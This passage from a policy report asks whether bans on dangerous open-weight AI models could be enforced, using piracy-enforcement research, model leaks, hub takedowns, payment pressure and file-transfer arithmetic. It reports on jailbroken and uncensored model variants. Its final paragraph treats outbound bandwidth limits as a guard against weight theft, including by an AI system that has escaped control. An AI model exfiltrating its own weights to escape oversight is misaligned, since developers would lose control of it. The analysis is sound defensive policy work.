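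Defenders of a ban can reply that not everyone who does harm is determined. Sexton told MPs that uncertainty about whether abuse-image models were legal led some people to do things they might not have done had they known the law. Clearly banning a model and removing easy downloads could stop such people. Determined users would also have fewer ready-made files and less public advice, so they would need more skill to run the model.

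This reply is convincing for abuse images, which someone with the right model can make in an afternoon. It may also apply to some cyberattacks, if a model can carry out most of the attack for an impulsive user. It is weaker for biological weapons, because someone prepared to spend months in a laboratory would probably also make the effort to find a banned file. A count of deleted copies would not show whether the ban had stopped that person.

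## What did enforcement against digital piracy achieve?

Enforcement against piracy reduced illegal copying, sometimes only for a few months, and won back some paying customers, but most popular works remained easy to find. Economists have studied these effects closely because a drop in piracy can produce a measurable rise in sales. In 2023, Meta also tried to use copyright law to contain a leak of its LLaMA model weights.

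### Suing services and their users

Napster, launched in 1999, let people swap music files. The songs stayed on users' own computers, but Napster's servers kept an index of who had which song. Record companies sued, a federal appeals court largely sided with them in February 2001, and Napster shut down its service that July. Many users moved to programs such as Kazaa and Grokster, which had no central index for a court to close. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company distributing such software is liable if it encourages people to infringe copyright. Grokster closed within months, though people who already had the program could keep sharing files without the company.

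What these suits achieved is hard to measure because they affected everybody at about the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after Napster's launch. Piracy may not explain the whole fall, but the suits didn't reverse it.

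From 2003 the American record industry also sued individuals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006) followed more than 2,000 users of file-sharing networks through a series of legal threats. Users became less willing to share infringing files, but most of the music remained available. A network can lose many of its members and still offer nearly every song, since it needs only a few copies of each.

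In April 2009, Sweden introduced a law that made it easier for copyright owners to identify suspected pirates and take them to court. Adermon and Liang (2014) compared Sweden with its neighbours and found that music sales rose by 36 per cent. Sales returned to normal after six months, probably because few prosecutions followed.

In France, an agency called HADOPI emailed warnings to people whose connections had been used for piracy, sent a registered letter if it happened again, and could refer a third case to a court with the power to suspend the person's internet access. Danaher, Smith, Telang and Chen (2014) found that sales on Apple's iTunes store in France rose by about 25 per cent relative to sales in five other European countries, and were still higher when the data ended in 2011. The rise began as the public learned of the law, before the agency had sent any warnings, so publicity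 may have mattered more than punishment. McKenzie (2017) found no increase in cinema revenue from similar laws in six countries. France abolished suspension as a penalty in 2013.

The Swedish result is a reason to doubt that long prison sentences would enforce a ban on AI models. People responded to a new threat, then stopped responding when they saw little sign of enforcement. Governments have also become less willing to act against individual users, an approach that Danaher and colleagues describe as costly and unpopular.

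### Notices, filters and their mistakes

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, a company that hosts files is not liable for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a copyright owner sends a valid notice. The user can reply with a counter-notice. GitHub, which hosts software projects, then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner sues, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*.

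Sending enough takedown notices can increase sales. Reimers (2016) studied a company that searched for pirated e-books, made websites remove them and had search engines drop the links. Sales of the protected titles rose by 15 per cent.

YouTube's Content ID system, introduced in 2007, finds copies of copyrighted works without waiting for a takedown notice. Copyright owners supply their recordings and films, and the software computes a fingerprint of each one and compares it with every upload. An owner can block a matching video, collect its advertising revenue or track its audience. Owners usually choose the revenue, which helps explain why they tolerate so many copies. A government that considers a model dangerous would have no equivalent incentive to tolerate copies of it.

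YouTube's transparency report for the first half of 2021 counted 722 million Content ID claims. Users disputed about 0.5 per cent of them and won 60 per cent of the disputes, so at least two million claims were either wrong or not defended by their owners. The number of mistakes could be much higher, because many people don't bother to object or are afraid to. The report doesn't show how much piracy the system prevented.

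Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) checked a random sample of 1,826 requests to remove links from Google's search results, drawn from a set of more than 108 million. In 4.2 per cent of the sample, the link clearly led to something other than the work the sender claimed to own. At that rate, the full set would contain about 4.5 million such mistakes. Another 28.4 per cent raised questions about their validity, for instance because the sender had not identified the work properly or the use might have been lawful. Most of these requests came from automated systems, so the figures don't describe every request a small website receives.

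Some senders also abuse the system to silence critics or hurt competitors. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that people who knowingly misrepresent material as infringing can be sued for damages. But a careless sender can claim to have made an honest mistake. The safest course for a host is to remove any file named in a notice, because it loses little by removing a lawful file and could lose its legal protection by keeping an unlawful one.

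If legislators copied this arrangement for prohibited models, hosts would have the same incentive, and bad notices would be harder to spot because nobody can look at a model's weights and tell whether it is prohibited.

### Removing files and blocking websites

In January 2012 American authorities seized Megaupload, a storage service that held more than 25,000 terabytes of mostly pirated files. Danaher and Smith (2014) compared countries where Megaupload had been popular with countries where few people used it. They estimated that the shutdown increased the studios' digital film revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the following 18 weeks. Peukert and colleagues (2017) found that cinema revenue after the shutdown rose for large films but fell for small independent ones, perhaps because pirates had been recommending the small films to paying customers.

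In 2011, police closed Kino.to, a German site that only linked to films stored elsewhere. Aguiar and colleagues (2018) found that visits to other pirate sites then rose, with no increase in lawful viewing, while new link sites took Kino.to's place. Poort and colleagues (2014) found no lasting fall in piracy after Dutch internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, which also held no films. Neither action removed the files, whereas closing Megaupload destroyed a huge collection that somebody would have had to upload again.

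Blocking can work if it covers enough sites at once. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues studied three rounds of court-ordered blocking in Britain: The Pirate Bay alone in May 2012, 19 sites in November 2013, and 53 more in November 2014. Each time, the country's six largest internet providers blocked their customers' access to the sites. The researchers used data from a company that pays people to let it record their web use.

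For 2014 they could follow 24,620 individuals. There was no unaffected group, so they asked whether people who had used the blocked sites heavily changed their behaviour more than light users did. In simplified form, their model is

ln(expected visits) = aᵢ + b × Post + c × (Post × Intensityᵢ)

where aᵢ captures person i's usual behaviour, Post is 1 after the block and 0 before it, and Intensityᵢ is the number of times a month that person used to visit the blocked sites. The effect of the block is c. For visits to paid streaming services, c was 0.0104. Somebody who had made ten visits a month to the blocked sites therefore used paid services about 11 per cent more than they otherwise would have, since e^(0.0104 × 10) is about 1.11. The method assumes that heavy and light users would have changed at the same rate without the block. For paid services, that was true of the three months beforehand.

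The table shows average monthly visits by the heaviest users of the blocked sites, in the three months before and after each round.

| Round | Blocked sites | Other pirate sites | Paid streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, one site | 231 → 12 | 96 → 115 | 2.7 → 2.0 |
| 2013, 19 sites | 52 → 5 | 15 → 9 | 3.9 → 6.8 |
| 2014, 53 sites | 85 → 16 | 179 → 62 | 1.0 → 3.2 |

After The Pirate Bay was blocked, its users went to other pirate sites and made no lasting move to paid services. The two larger rounds of blocking increased the use of paid services by 7 to 12 per cent among the people affected. The 2014 round also appears to have brought in new subscribers. Danaher and colleagues think that people whose usual sites had all gone found it troublesome to look for new ones they could trust, and that some decided to pay instead.

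The study followed people for only three months after each round of blocking, so it does not show whether the gains lasted. For 2012 and 2013 the company released only averages for ten groups of users, and under a stricter statistical test the 2013 rise in paid viewing had a p-value of 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Heavy users' visits to other pirate sites were already falling before the 2014 block, so the apparent fall exaggerates the block's effect. In an earlier version of the paper, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclosed that their research centre receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which had no control over the work. Danaher told TorrentFreak, a news site about piracy, that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*).

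A government that wanted to restrict a model would do better to approach all the main hubs at once than one at a time, starting with Hugging Face. It should also try to remove the stored weights before the pages that link to them.

### Why BitTorrent has no central copy

BitTorrent, released in 2001, lets people download a file from one another. A small torrent file describes how the large file is divided into pieces and gives a hash of each. The user's program finds other people who have some of the pieces, through a server called a tracker or a directory that users' computers maintain. It collects different pieces from different people, checks each against its hash and puts the file together. Meanwhile, it uploads the pieces it has to anyone who needs them.

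Deleting one person's copy therefore doesn't stop others from downloading the file, as long as the people still online have every piece between them.

Enforcers can still reach the websites that list torrents, the operators of trackers, and the users. Everyone sharing a file can see the others' internet addresses, so an investigator can join in, record the addresses and ask a court to make the internet provider name the subscribers. An address identifies only a connection, which a whole household may share, but recognising the file is easy because the hashes ensure that every complete download is an exact copy.

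BitTorrent also makes it harder to separate possessing a file from supplying it, because people can upload a file while they download it. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports on a case in which authors accuse Meta of sharing pirated books while downloading them to train AI. Meta has argued that the uploading was part of a lawful use, and the dispute is ongoing. Under a ban on AI models, somebody who used BitTorrent to get a prohibited model could also be charged with supplying it.

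People already distribute open-weight models this way. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum (December 2026) describes a members-only archive with 33 entries, totalling about 936 gigabytes. Of these, 23 are models that somebody had altered to stop them refusing requests. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that only one person still holds, a sign that the archive depends on volunteers to keep rare files online. The original repositories were all still on Hugging Face on 1 December, so the archive's ability to preserve models after a takedown was still untested. An obscure model can disappear when its last holder switches off a computer, although a public site that lists models as torrents advertises that nobody can take them down. That claim may be true of popular models that thousands of people share.

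### Would users have a lawful alternative?

Streaming gave pirates an easy lawful option, which makes the British results harder to interpret. Netflix launched in the United Kingdom in January 2012, four months before the block on The Pirate Bay. By late 2013 paid services were more popular. The group that used the blocked sites least visited paid services about twice a month, compared with 0.3 times for the equivalent group in 2012. The larger blocks may have worked better partly because more people knew of lawful alternatives. Danaher and colleagues' comparison cannot fully separate that explanation from the number of sites blocked.

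Whether a banned model would have a substitute depends on what people want from it. A company that uses one for accounting would probably switch quickly to a lawful model of similar ability if the price was right. Some users choose open weights to keep their data on their own machines or to avoid depending on a supplier, so a safer open-weight replacement would suit more people than a closed model.

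The piracy studies measure how many customers switched to lawful services such as Netflix when piracy became inconvenient. People who want sexual images of children or help with a biological weapon have no lawful alternative, because the ban exists to deny them those things. The studies are therefore a poor guide to how such people would behave.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop soon reported that anyone could easily download them through several torrents. In a June letter to Meta's chief executive, two US senators complained that the full model had appeared online within days of its release and that the company's vetting seemed to have been minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from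 Meta*).

On 20 March, 17 days after the 4chan post, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) named one repository, which offered a tool for downloading LLaMA. The contractor had reviewed a "representative number" of the copies that other users had made of the repository, and believed that all or most of them also infringed. GitHub disabled the whole network of 403 repositories. If hosts accepted a sample as evidence about a whole family of models, an enforcer could just as easily remove hundreds of harmless models along with one that was prohibited.

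According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, the user affected by the takedown sent a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. GitHub restored it, and Meta does not appear to have sued. Henderson and Lemley (2025) write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that Meta eventually gave up sending notices as the model spread and recipients contested them. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that let most people use them.

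Meta still uses some legal pressure. In May 2026, a project that published altered Llama models removed them from the repositories it controlled after Meta sent it a legal notice (AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*). A legal threat can work on a publisher that wants to avoid a lawsuit, even if nobody knows how a court would rule.

Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026 with a leak of source code rather than model weights. On 31 March it accidentally released about 500,000 lines of code for its programming tool Claude Code, and people copied them across GitHub within hours (Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*). heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports more than 8,100 takedown requests and describes the spread as hard to contain. Copyright covers source code more clearly than weights, so doubtful legal rights don't fully explain Meta's difficulties.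 Both companies were also trying to remove files that thousands of people had already seen.

### Do developers hold copyright in weights?

A DMCA notice has legal force only if there is a copyright to infringe. If model weights are not protected by copyright, a host can safely ignore the notice, because it risks losing only a defence against copyright claims.

Henderson and Lemley think American copyright law probably doesn't protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office has refused to register pictures that a program generated from a person's instructions. Developers choose the training data and the method, but the training program sets the individual weights. Henderson and Lemley compare the developer to a person instructing a commissioned artist. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and this exclusion may cover weights because they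 are the steps by which a model turns an input into an output.

The best counterargument is that courts protect ordinary software's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though nobody can read it. A person who downloads a model copies the whole file, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights.

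A developer could also claim copyright in its selection of training data, but gathering whatever is on the web involves little creative choice, and the developer rarely owns the texts. The claim would also be risky, because a developer that told a court its model contained the training data would help the authors and musicians who argue the same thing in suits against it, as GEMA did in Munich.

These are predictions about how American judges would rule. Henderson and Lemley admit that copyright may well protect the software used to train or run a model. The uncertainty is enough to encourage counter-notices, because a developer that sues to enforce its rights might lose them permanently.

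Copyright would be a poor basis for a ban even if it covered model weights. Only the owner can enforce it, and the owner of an open-weight model has usually given everyone permission to copy. Moonshot could hardly send takedown notices against people who share Kimi K3 under its licence, and the US government could not send them on its behalf. The maker of an abuse-image generator does not want it removed. Legislators would need to give officials their own power to order removal, which they could do in a law that made supplying the model illegal. Hosts would then have a duty to remove the weights under the ban, regardless of who, if anyone, owned them.

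### Fewer copies or almost none

Enforcement against piracy can succeed even if most copyrighted works remain available illegally. A studio that earns 8 per cent more after a piracy site is shut down has benefited, even if some people still pirate its work. Enforcement against models tuned to produce abuse images can also succeed while copies remain available, so the methods that worked best against piracy are worth copying there.

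A ban on weights that could help someone kill thousands of people has a much harder goal than anti-piracy enforcement, because it must keep the weights from people determined to get them. None of these studies shows enforcement doing that with a popular file. The block on 53 sites cut visits to them by 88 per cent but removed no films from the internet.

Delaying the spread of copies also helps less with a dangerous model than with a pirated film. A new film earns much of its money in the first few months, so a studio gains a lot by keeping pirated copies scarce for that long. Weights that can help design a pathogen will be just as capable in five years, though defences may have improved by then.

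## Can model hubs, payment processors and hosts cut off distribution?

People who share or run an open-weight model usually depend on a few companies to store it, run it, process payments or host a website. Those companies can make a banned model much harder to get, but they can't remove copies from private disks. MacCarthy's case for an enforceable ban relies on this dependence, for which there is some evidence. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos online to a few models, including the open-weight video generator Wan, and finds that a few platforms distribute most of Wan's variants.

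The table shows what each kind of service can know about a model file and what it can stop.

| Service | What it can know | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | The weights, their hashes and the page that describes them | Downloads of that model from its site |
| Code site, such as GitHub | Usually only the software that fetches or runs a model | Access to that software |
| Cloud storage or file host | The file, unless the customer encrypted it | Access to that copy |
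| Inference provider | The weights, users' requests and the outputs | Use of that model on its machines |
| Payment processor | What kind of business the site is | The site's card income |
| Domain or network provider | The site's name or address | Access to the whole site |

Hubs and inference providers, which run models for customers, are in the best position to act because they hold the weights and can remove one model without affecting the rest. A payment processor doesn't handle the weights, so it can only cut off a whole site, or threaten to, in the hope that the owners will change their rules.

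In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) measured how image generators spread across these services. They searched eight hubs for models whose pages advertised a use that the hubs' policies prohibit or restrict. By the end of May 2026, they had counted 23,947 such models, including separate versions and copies. About three quarters offered sexual or nude images, which are often legal, and 1,105 offered sexual content involving minors.

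They also found 1,102 projects on GitHub that used such models, but only six that stored the weights. Taking down a GitHub project, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak, therefore rarely removes a model. Two inference providers offered 3,930 of the models, nearly all through one company, which could withdraw them all at once.

### Payment pressure on Civitai

Civitai hosted more of these models than any other hub. In spring 2025, payment companies pressed it to change its rules. It tightened them on 23 April but still lost its card processor in May. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai announced it would pause card payments from 23 May. After that, users could no longer buy Buzz, the site's currency for generating images, or start new memberships.

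The same month, Civitai announced a ban on models designed to depict real people. Civitai cited new legislation in the United States and Europe as well as pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so payment pressure may not explain the whole decision. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models.

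Users had time to prepare. They began organising an archive earlier in May, when Civitai indicated that changes were coming, and the company gave uploaders a short period before removing anything. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. Officials who want a prohibited model removed should therefore not announce the order until the hubs have carried it out.

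The copies on Hugging Face amounted to about a tenth of the deletions. 404 Media may have missed some, and the archivists were still working, but the ban probably made many of the less popular models harder to find.

### Did Hugging Face remove the copies?

404 Media's reporter found the copies using SHA-256 hashes of the originals, and Wagner and Cetinic supplied those hashes. Hugging Face could have made the same comparison at upload, since its storage system already computes a SHA-256 hash for each large file.

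Hugging Face would also have needed Civitai's list and a rule that clearly covered the models. Its policy banned sexual content created without explicit consent but did not expressly ban models of real people. Two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, which somebody might want for satire. A match with Civitai's list would have shown only that Civitai had banned the file.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face had removed some of the copies by 24 July 2025, after journalists sent it links to the models they had reviewed. Several others were still available, as were the accounts of the most prolific uploaders. Hugging Face said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they found.

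Similar models were still easy to find in 2026. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board where users request and trade AI-made sexual images of real people. They collected links to 1,451 sexually explicit models, and 98.7 per cent of the links led to a single archive site. Of the models on that site, 63 per cent had disappeared at least once from the hub that first published them, usually Civitai or Hugging Face, but people could still download them through other links.

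Wang and colleagues found that storage was similarly concentrated. They traced one archive's links to 3,820 model files on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories that belonged to only 424 accounts. Civitai had already removed 997 of the 8,318 models the archive listed.

Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. That would help, but these figures suggest that removing models after publication could also achieve more than it has. Hugging Face could break thousands of download links by checking a few hundred accounts. The Megaupload case suggests that breaking the links would probably do more than closing the archive's website.

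### Models that run on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also lets people use models without downloading them. Its users can build Spaces, which are small web applications that run a model for anyone with a browser. Hugging Face has more control over a Space than over a downloaded file because it can switch the Space off.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task on 25 June 2026. An AI model then read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent showed signs of checking their output, and none checked users' requests or uploaded pictures. The study also tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a clothed person. Seven undressed the person in response to a single plain request.

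To learn what people wanted from such tools, the team set up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned only an error message. The Spaces received 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages in a week, and an AI model classed 73 per cent as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent were for undressing or otherwise sexualising somebody in the uploaded picture, and 95 per cent of those people were women. About 53 requests, or 6.7 per cent of the sexual ones, targeted a minor. Recognisable public figures made up only 3.6 per cent of the targets.

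Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. That is doubtful, because people who received an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and those refused by other services may be especially likely to try an unfamiliar tool. The study counted requests, so it doesn't show what share of users made abusive ones. But it is good evidence that people regularly try to use ordinary image editors for abuse.

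Two days after the study came out, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. Her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) cites a WIRED report of the company's response, in which Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards and said it was working on the problem, but said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan gave the company until 20 August to say whether it had ever tried, how many Spaces it had removed, and how people could report a tool used to make intimate images of them.

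Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, also referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service that takes reports of illegal online content.

Hugging Face may be right that it can't easily filter everything. Users write their own programs for Spaces, so requests and images don't all arrive in one format that the company could check. But it can find out what a Space will do without reading anyone's requests. AI Forensics' project web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes a prototype that the group added on 5 August. The prototype tests whether an application can make non-consensual intimate images, and it automatically found Spaces that could.

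Removing every Space that fails such a test would be too harsh. Seven of the nine leading models failed the manual version, so most of the popular image editors would disappear along with the tools people built for abuse. Hugging Face could instead require authors to filter the output, then rerun the test.

### What the law requires of hosts

Britain's new offence of possessing or supplying an abuse-image generator will give hosts a reason to act on generators they know about, but not to search for others. The exemption for hosts in section 46B, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created, depends on what the company knew when the user uploaded the file and how promptly it acts after learning that the file is a generator. The section doesn't specify how many hours or days the company has to act.

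Companies that only carry data across a network have a broader exemption, provided they don't start the transmission, choose who receives it or alter its contents. A service that keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery must promptly remove them once it knows that the original is gone or that a court has ordered its removal.

It is harder to say when a hub "knows" about a model than when a website knows about a photograph, because nobody can recognise a model on sight. A complaint may therefore leave the hub suspicious but uncertain. A match with an official hash list would be much stronger evidence, but a hub will find a match only if it checks the list.

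The exemption for stored files may not protect a hub that also runs the model. The offence also covers services, so a Space that produces abuse images could itself be a generator. The hub would then probably have to prove that it didn't know what the Space was and had no cause to suspect it, which would be difficult after a credible complaint. Under section 46C, directors and managers also commit the offence if the company does so with their consent or connivance.

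The US Take It Down Act of 2025 sets a fixed deadline for removal, but it applies to images and videos. Since May 2026, websites that mainly carry users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Act covers AI-made images of real people, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. Victims still have to work out how each site classifies such material, and *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) found that platforms use inconsistent terms for it.

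The 48-hour duty covers images, so it doesn't apply to a file of weights. Hugging Face lets developers put sample pictures on a model's page. If the Act covers the site, a woman who found a sexual picture of herself there could have it removed within two days, but the model that produced it could stay online. Congress could extend the duty to models trained to depict one person. That person could then report the model, and the hub could find exact copies by hash. This wouldn't work for a general-purpose model that might help with a biological weapon, because there is no depicted victim to report it.

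On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December, subject to formal adoption by the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as aimed at the companies that develop these systems and the people who misuse them. It is less clear how far the ban would bind a hub that only hosts other people's models.

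American hosts have broad protection from civil claims over what users upload, but not from federal criminal law. If Congress made it a crime to possess a model, it would need to add an exemption like the one in section 46B. Otherwise a cautious hub might refuse any model that hadn't been officially tested.

### Does anyone ask hubs to block models by hash?

Child-safety organisations have asked hubs to do more, but mostly in general terms. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American child-safety organisation Thorn have published a voluntary safety protocol for AI developers and model hosts. As described in AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the protocol contains principles for building models that are harder to adapt for making CSAM. It suggests that hosts use monitoring, access controls and response processes to identify and limit misuse.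 It also lists unsolved problems, such as reliably detecting CSAM in training data and model outputs. AISI's description doesn't mention blocking known models by hash.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) calls for clear government standards for safe model design and offers help with independent audits before and after launch. Audits could improve new models from cooperative developers, but would do little about an adapter an offender has already uploaded.

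Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs exchange the hashes or other identifiers of models that break their rules, keep track of copies on other sites, and tell one another when they remove something. The IWF could run such an exchange for abuse-image generators alongside its list of abuse images. Exact hashes would probably catch many copies, because about 95 per cent of the models Wang and colleagues counted were adapters, which people often share unchanged.

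A shared list would work best if it recorded why each model was on it. A hub in any country could block a model that produces abuse images of a named child, but it might reasonably keep one that another hub removed for drawing a copyrighted cartoon character.

### Models tuned for cyberattacks

Hubs have less evidence to act on when a model is dangerous because of a general ability. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or to generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found others with similar descriptions still available in November, and the company did not explain why it had removed only one. In July, Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels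 indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

Security staff may legitimately need a model without safeguards to examine real attack code, as Hugging Face did after its own break-in. But GLM-5.3 can be dangerous however its page describes it. Anthropic found that it wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts and, in a separate test, complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were gone. If a hub judges models by their descriptions, it will remove the most candidly described ones and leave equally capable ones online.

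Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but thinks offering ready-made versions to everybody is a different matter. A list based on official tests would spare moderators from guessing a developer's purpose.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may make the hub less likely to remove models voluntarily, because Nvidia profits when people run open models and its chief executive published the July letter defending them.

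### When payment companies set the rules

Payment companies got results from Civitai within weeks, but the rule they helped bring about covered every model of a real person, including models for political satire and presumably those that people had made of themselves. A processor that wants to protect its reputation has little reason to separate lawful uses from unlawful ones. It can't inspect the models, and it doesn't have to give their users a hearing. Similarly, in July 2025 the online games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including legal ones, after pressure from payment companies.

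Payment pressure also works only on people who need payments. Wang and colleagues found a group of 668 linked models promoting a custom model service that had completed 914 commissions. Losing its payment accounts could put such a service out of business. The volunteers who copied Civitai's models to Hugging Face were apparently giving them away, so processors had no payments to block.

A government could legally require payment companies to help enforce a ban, as the United States has done for unlawful online gambling since 2006. The law could require them to act only against sites that kept supplying a prohibited model after an official order, and let those sites challenge the order in court. Lawful users would then know what the rule was and who had made it.

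### Foreign hubs

Stricter rules on one hub can send models elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the policy-breaking models created in April 2025 were on the archive site they studied. Of those, 79 per cent had appeared there on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. So many uploads in one day look more like bulk copying by archivists than thousands of developers choosing to move. Civitai received almost as many new uploads of such models in May (446) as in April (451).

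Civitai's ban on models of real people may also have led some users to move to 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that the sharing of models and related tools rose there in July and August 2025, after the ban, but the rise was brief and may have had other causes.

Whether a foreign hub would host a banned model depends on the kind of model. China bans pornography, so ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba runs, is unlikely to host many sexual image generators. Wang and colleagues found only 20 of the image models they counted there, compared with 621 on Hugging Face and 10,678 on Civitai, though their keyword search may have missed some. But LiblibAI, another Chinese site, had 1,708, so Chinese law doesn't guarantee that a hub will be free of them.

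ModelScope would be much more likely to host a general-purpose model that the United States banned and China did not. Chinese developers already publish open-weight models there, and Alibaba would have little reason to remove one that was legal in China. An American court could order internet providers to block the site, but the British piracy studies suggest that blocking a single site achieves little. The block would also cut Americans off from the lawful models on ModelScope. If the United States and China agreed on even a short list of prohibited models, Alibaba could remove only those files.

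## Do large files make frontier models hard to spread?

The largest open-weight models take hours to download and need more memory than almost anyone has at home. Their size makes them very hard to run but only briefly delays sharing, and both problems shrink as developers fit similar abilities into smaller files.

### File sizes and transfer times

The size of a model file in bytes is roughly

S = N × b / 8

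where N is the number of weights and b is the number of bits that store each one. A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. For Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits, the formula gives 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, because the 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for each small block of weights and some parts probably use more bits.

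Sending S bytes over a connection that carries R bits per second takes 8S/R seconds. At 1 gigabit per second, a fast home connection, 500 gigabytes takes about 67 minutes and 2 terabytes about 4.4 hours. At 100 megabits per second, the same transfers take about 11 and 44 hours.

Storing the weights is cheap. Portable hard disks that hold 4 or 5 terabytes have typically cost between $100 and $200 in recent years, and each has room for two or three copies of Kimi K3.

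The table applies both formulas to some of the largest open-weight models of 2026, and to one smaller model for comparison. Most of the weight counts come from SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures*. The counts for Qwen3.8-2.4T and GLM-5.3-Flash come from *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026), an article that an AI system appears to have written.

| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits | Time at 1 gigabit/s | Time at 100 megabits/s |
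|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 31 hours |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion | 1.2 TB | 2.7 hours | 27 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 1.8 hours | 18 hours |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 11 hours |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 50 minutes | 8 hours |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 billion | 160 GB | 21 minutes | 3.6 hours |

In November, Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3 (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

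Large files have not kept people from downloading frontier models. Kimi K3 had 2.78 million downloads on Hugging Face by 1 September, five weeks after its release, according to Park's article. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 11.7 million for Kimi K2.5 by 23 May and 24.8 million for DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model with 671 billion weights. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights are still far more popular, accounting for about three quarters of the downloads they tracked. But Qwen3.8-2.4T, nearly as large as K3, had only 38,800 downloads in its first three weeks, so factors other than size also affect how widely a model spreads.

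These figures do not measure the number of copies. Hugging Face records a download whenever software requests a model's files, so automated tests and repeated requests inflate the total, but a company that downloads a model once and installs it on a thousand machines adds only one download. If all 2.78 million downloads of K3 had been complete, Hugging Face would have sent out 4.3 million terabytes in five weeks, an average of about 11 trillion bits per second. Many were probably partial or repeated. Even if only one in a thousand was complete, Hugging Face would still have sent out about 2,800 full copies.

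### Theft from a guarded data centre

Size gives the most protection to a closed model whose weights have never left the developer's servers. Those servers send out mostly text. A million words of English take up about 6 megabytes, so the developer can limit outgoing traffic severely without disturbing its customers. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model.

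Suppose a company lets no more than 10 megabits per second leave the machines that hold its weights, except for transfers that staff approve. Copying out 2 terabytes would take at least 18.5 days, instead of 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second. The limit gives security staff more time to notice a steady flow of data that no customer requested. It works equally well against a spy, a dishonest employee or an AI system that has escaped control.

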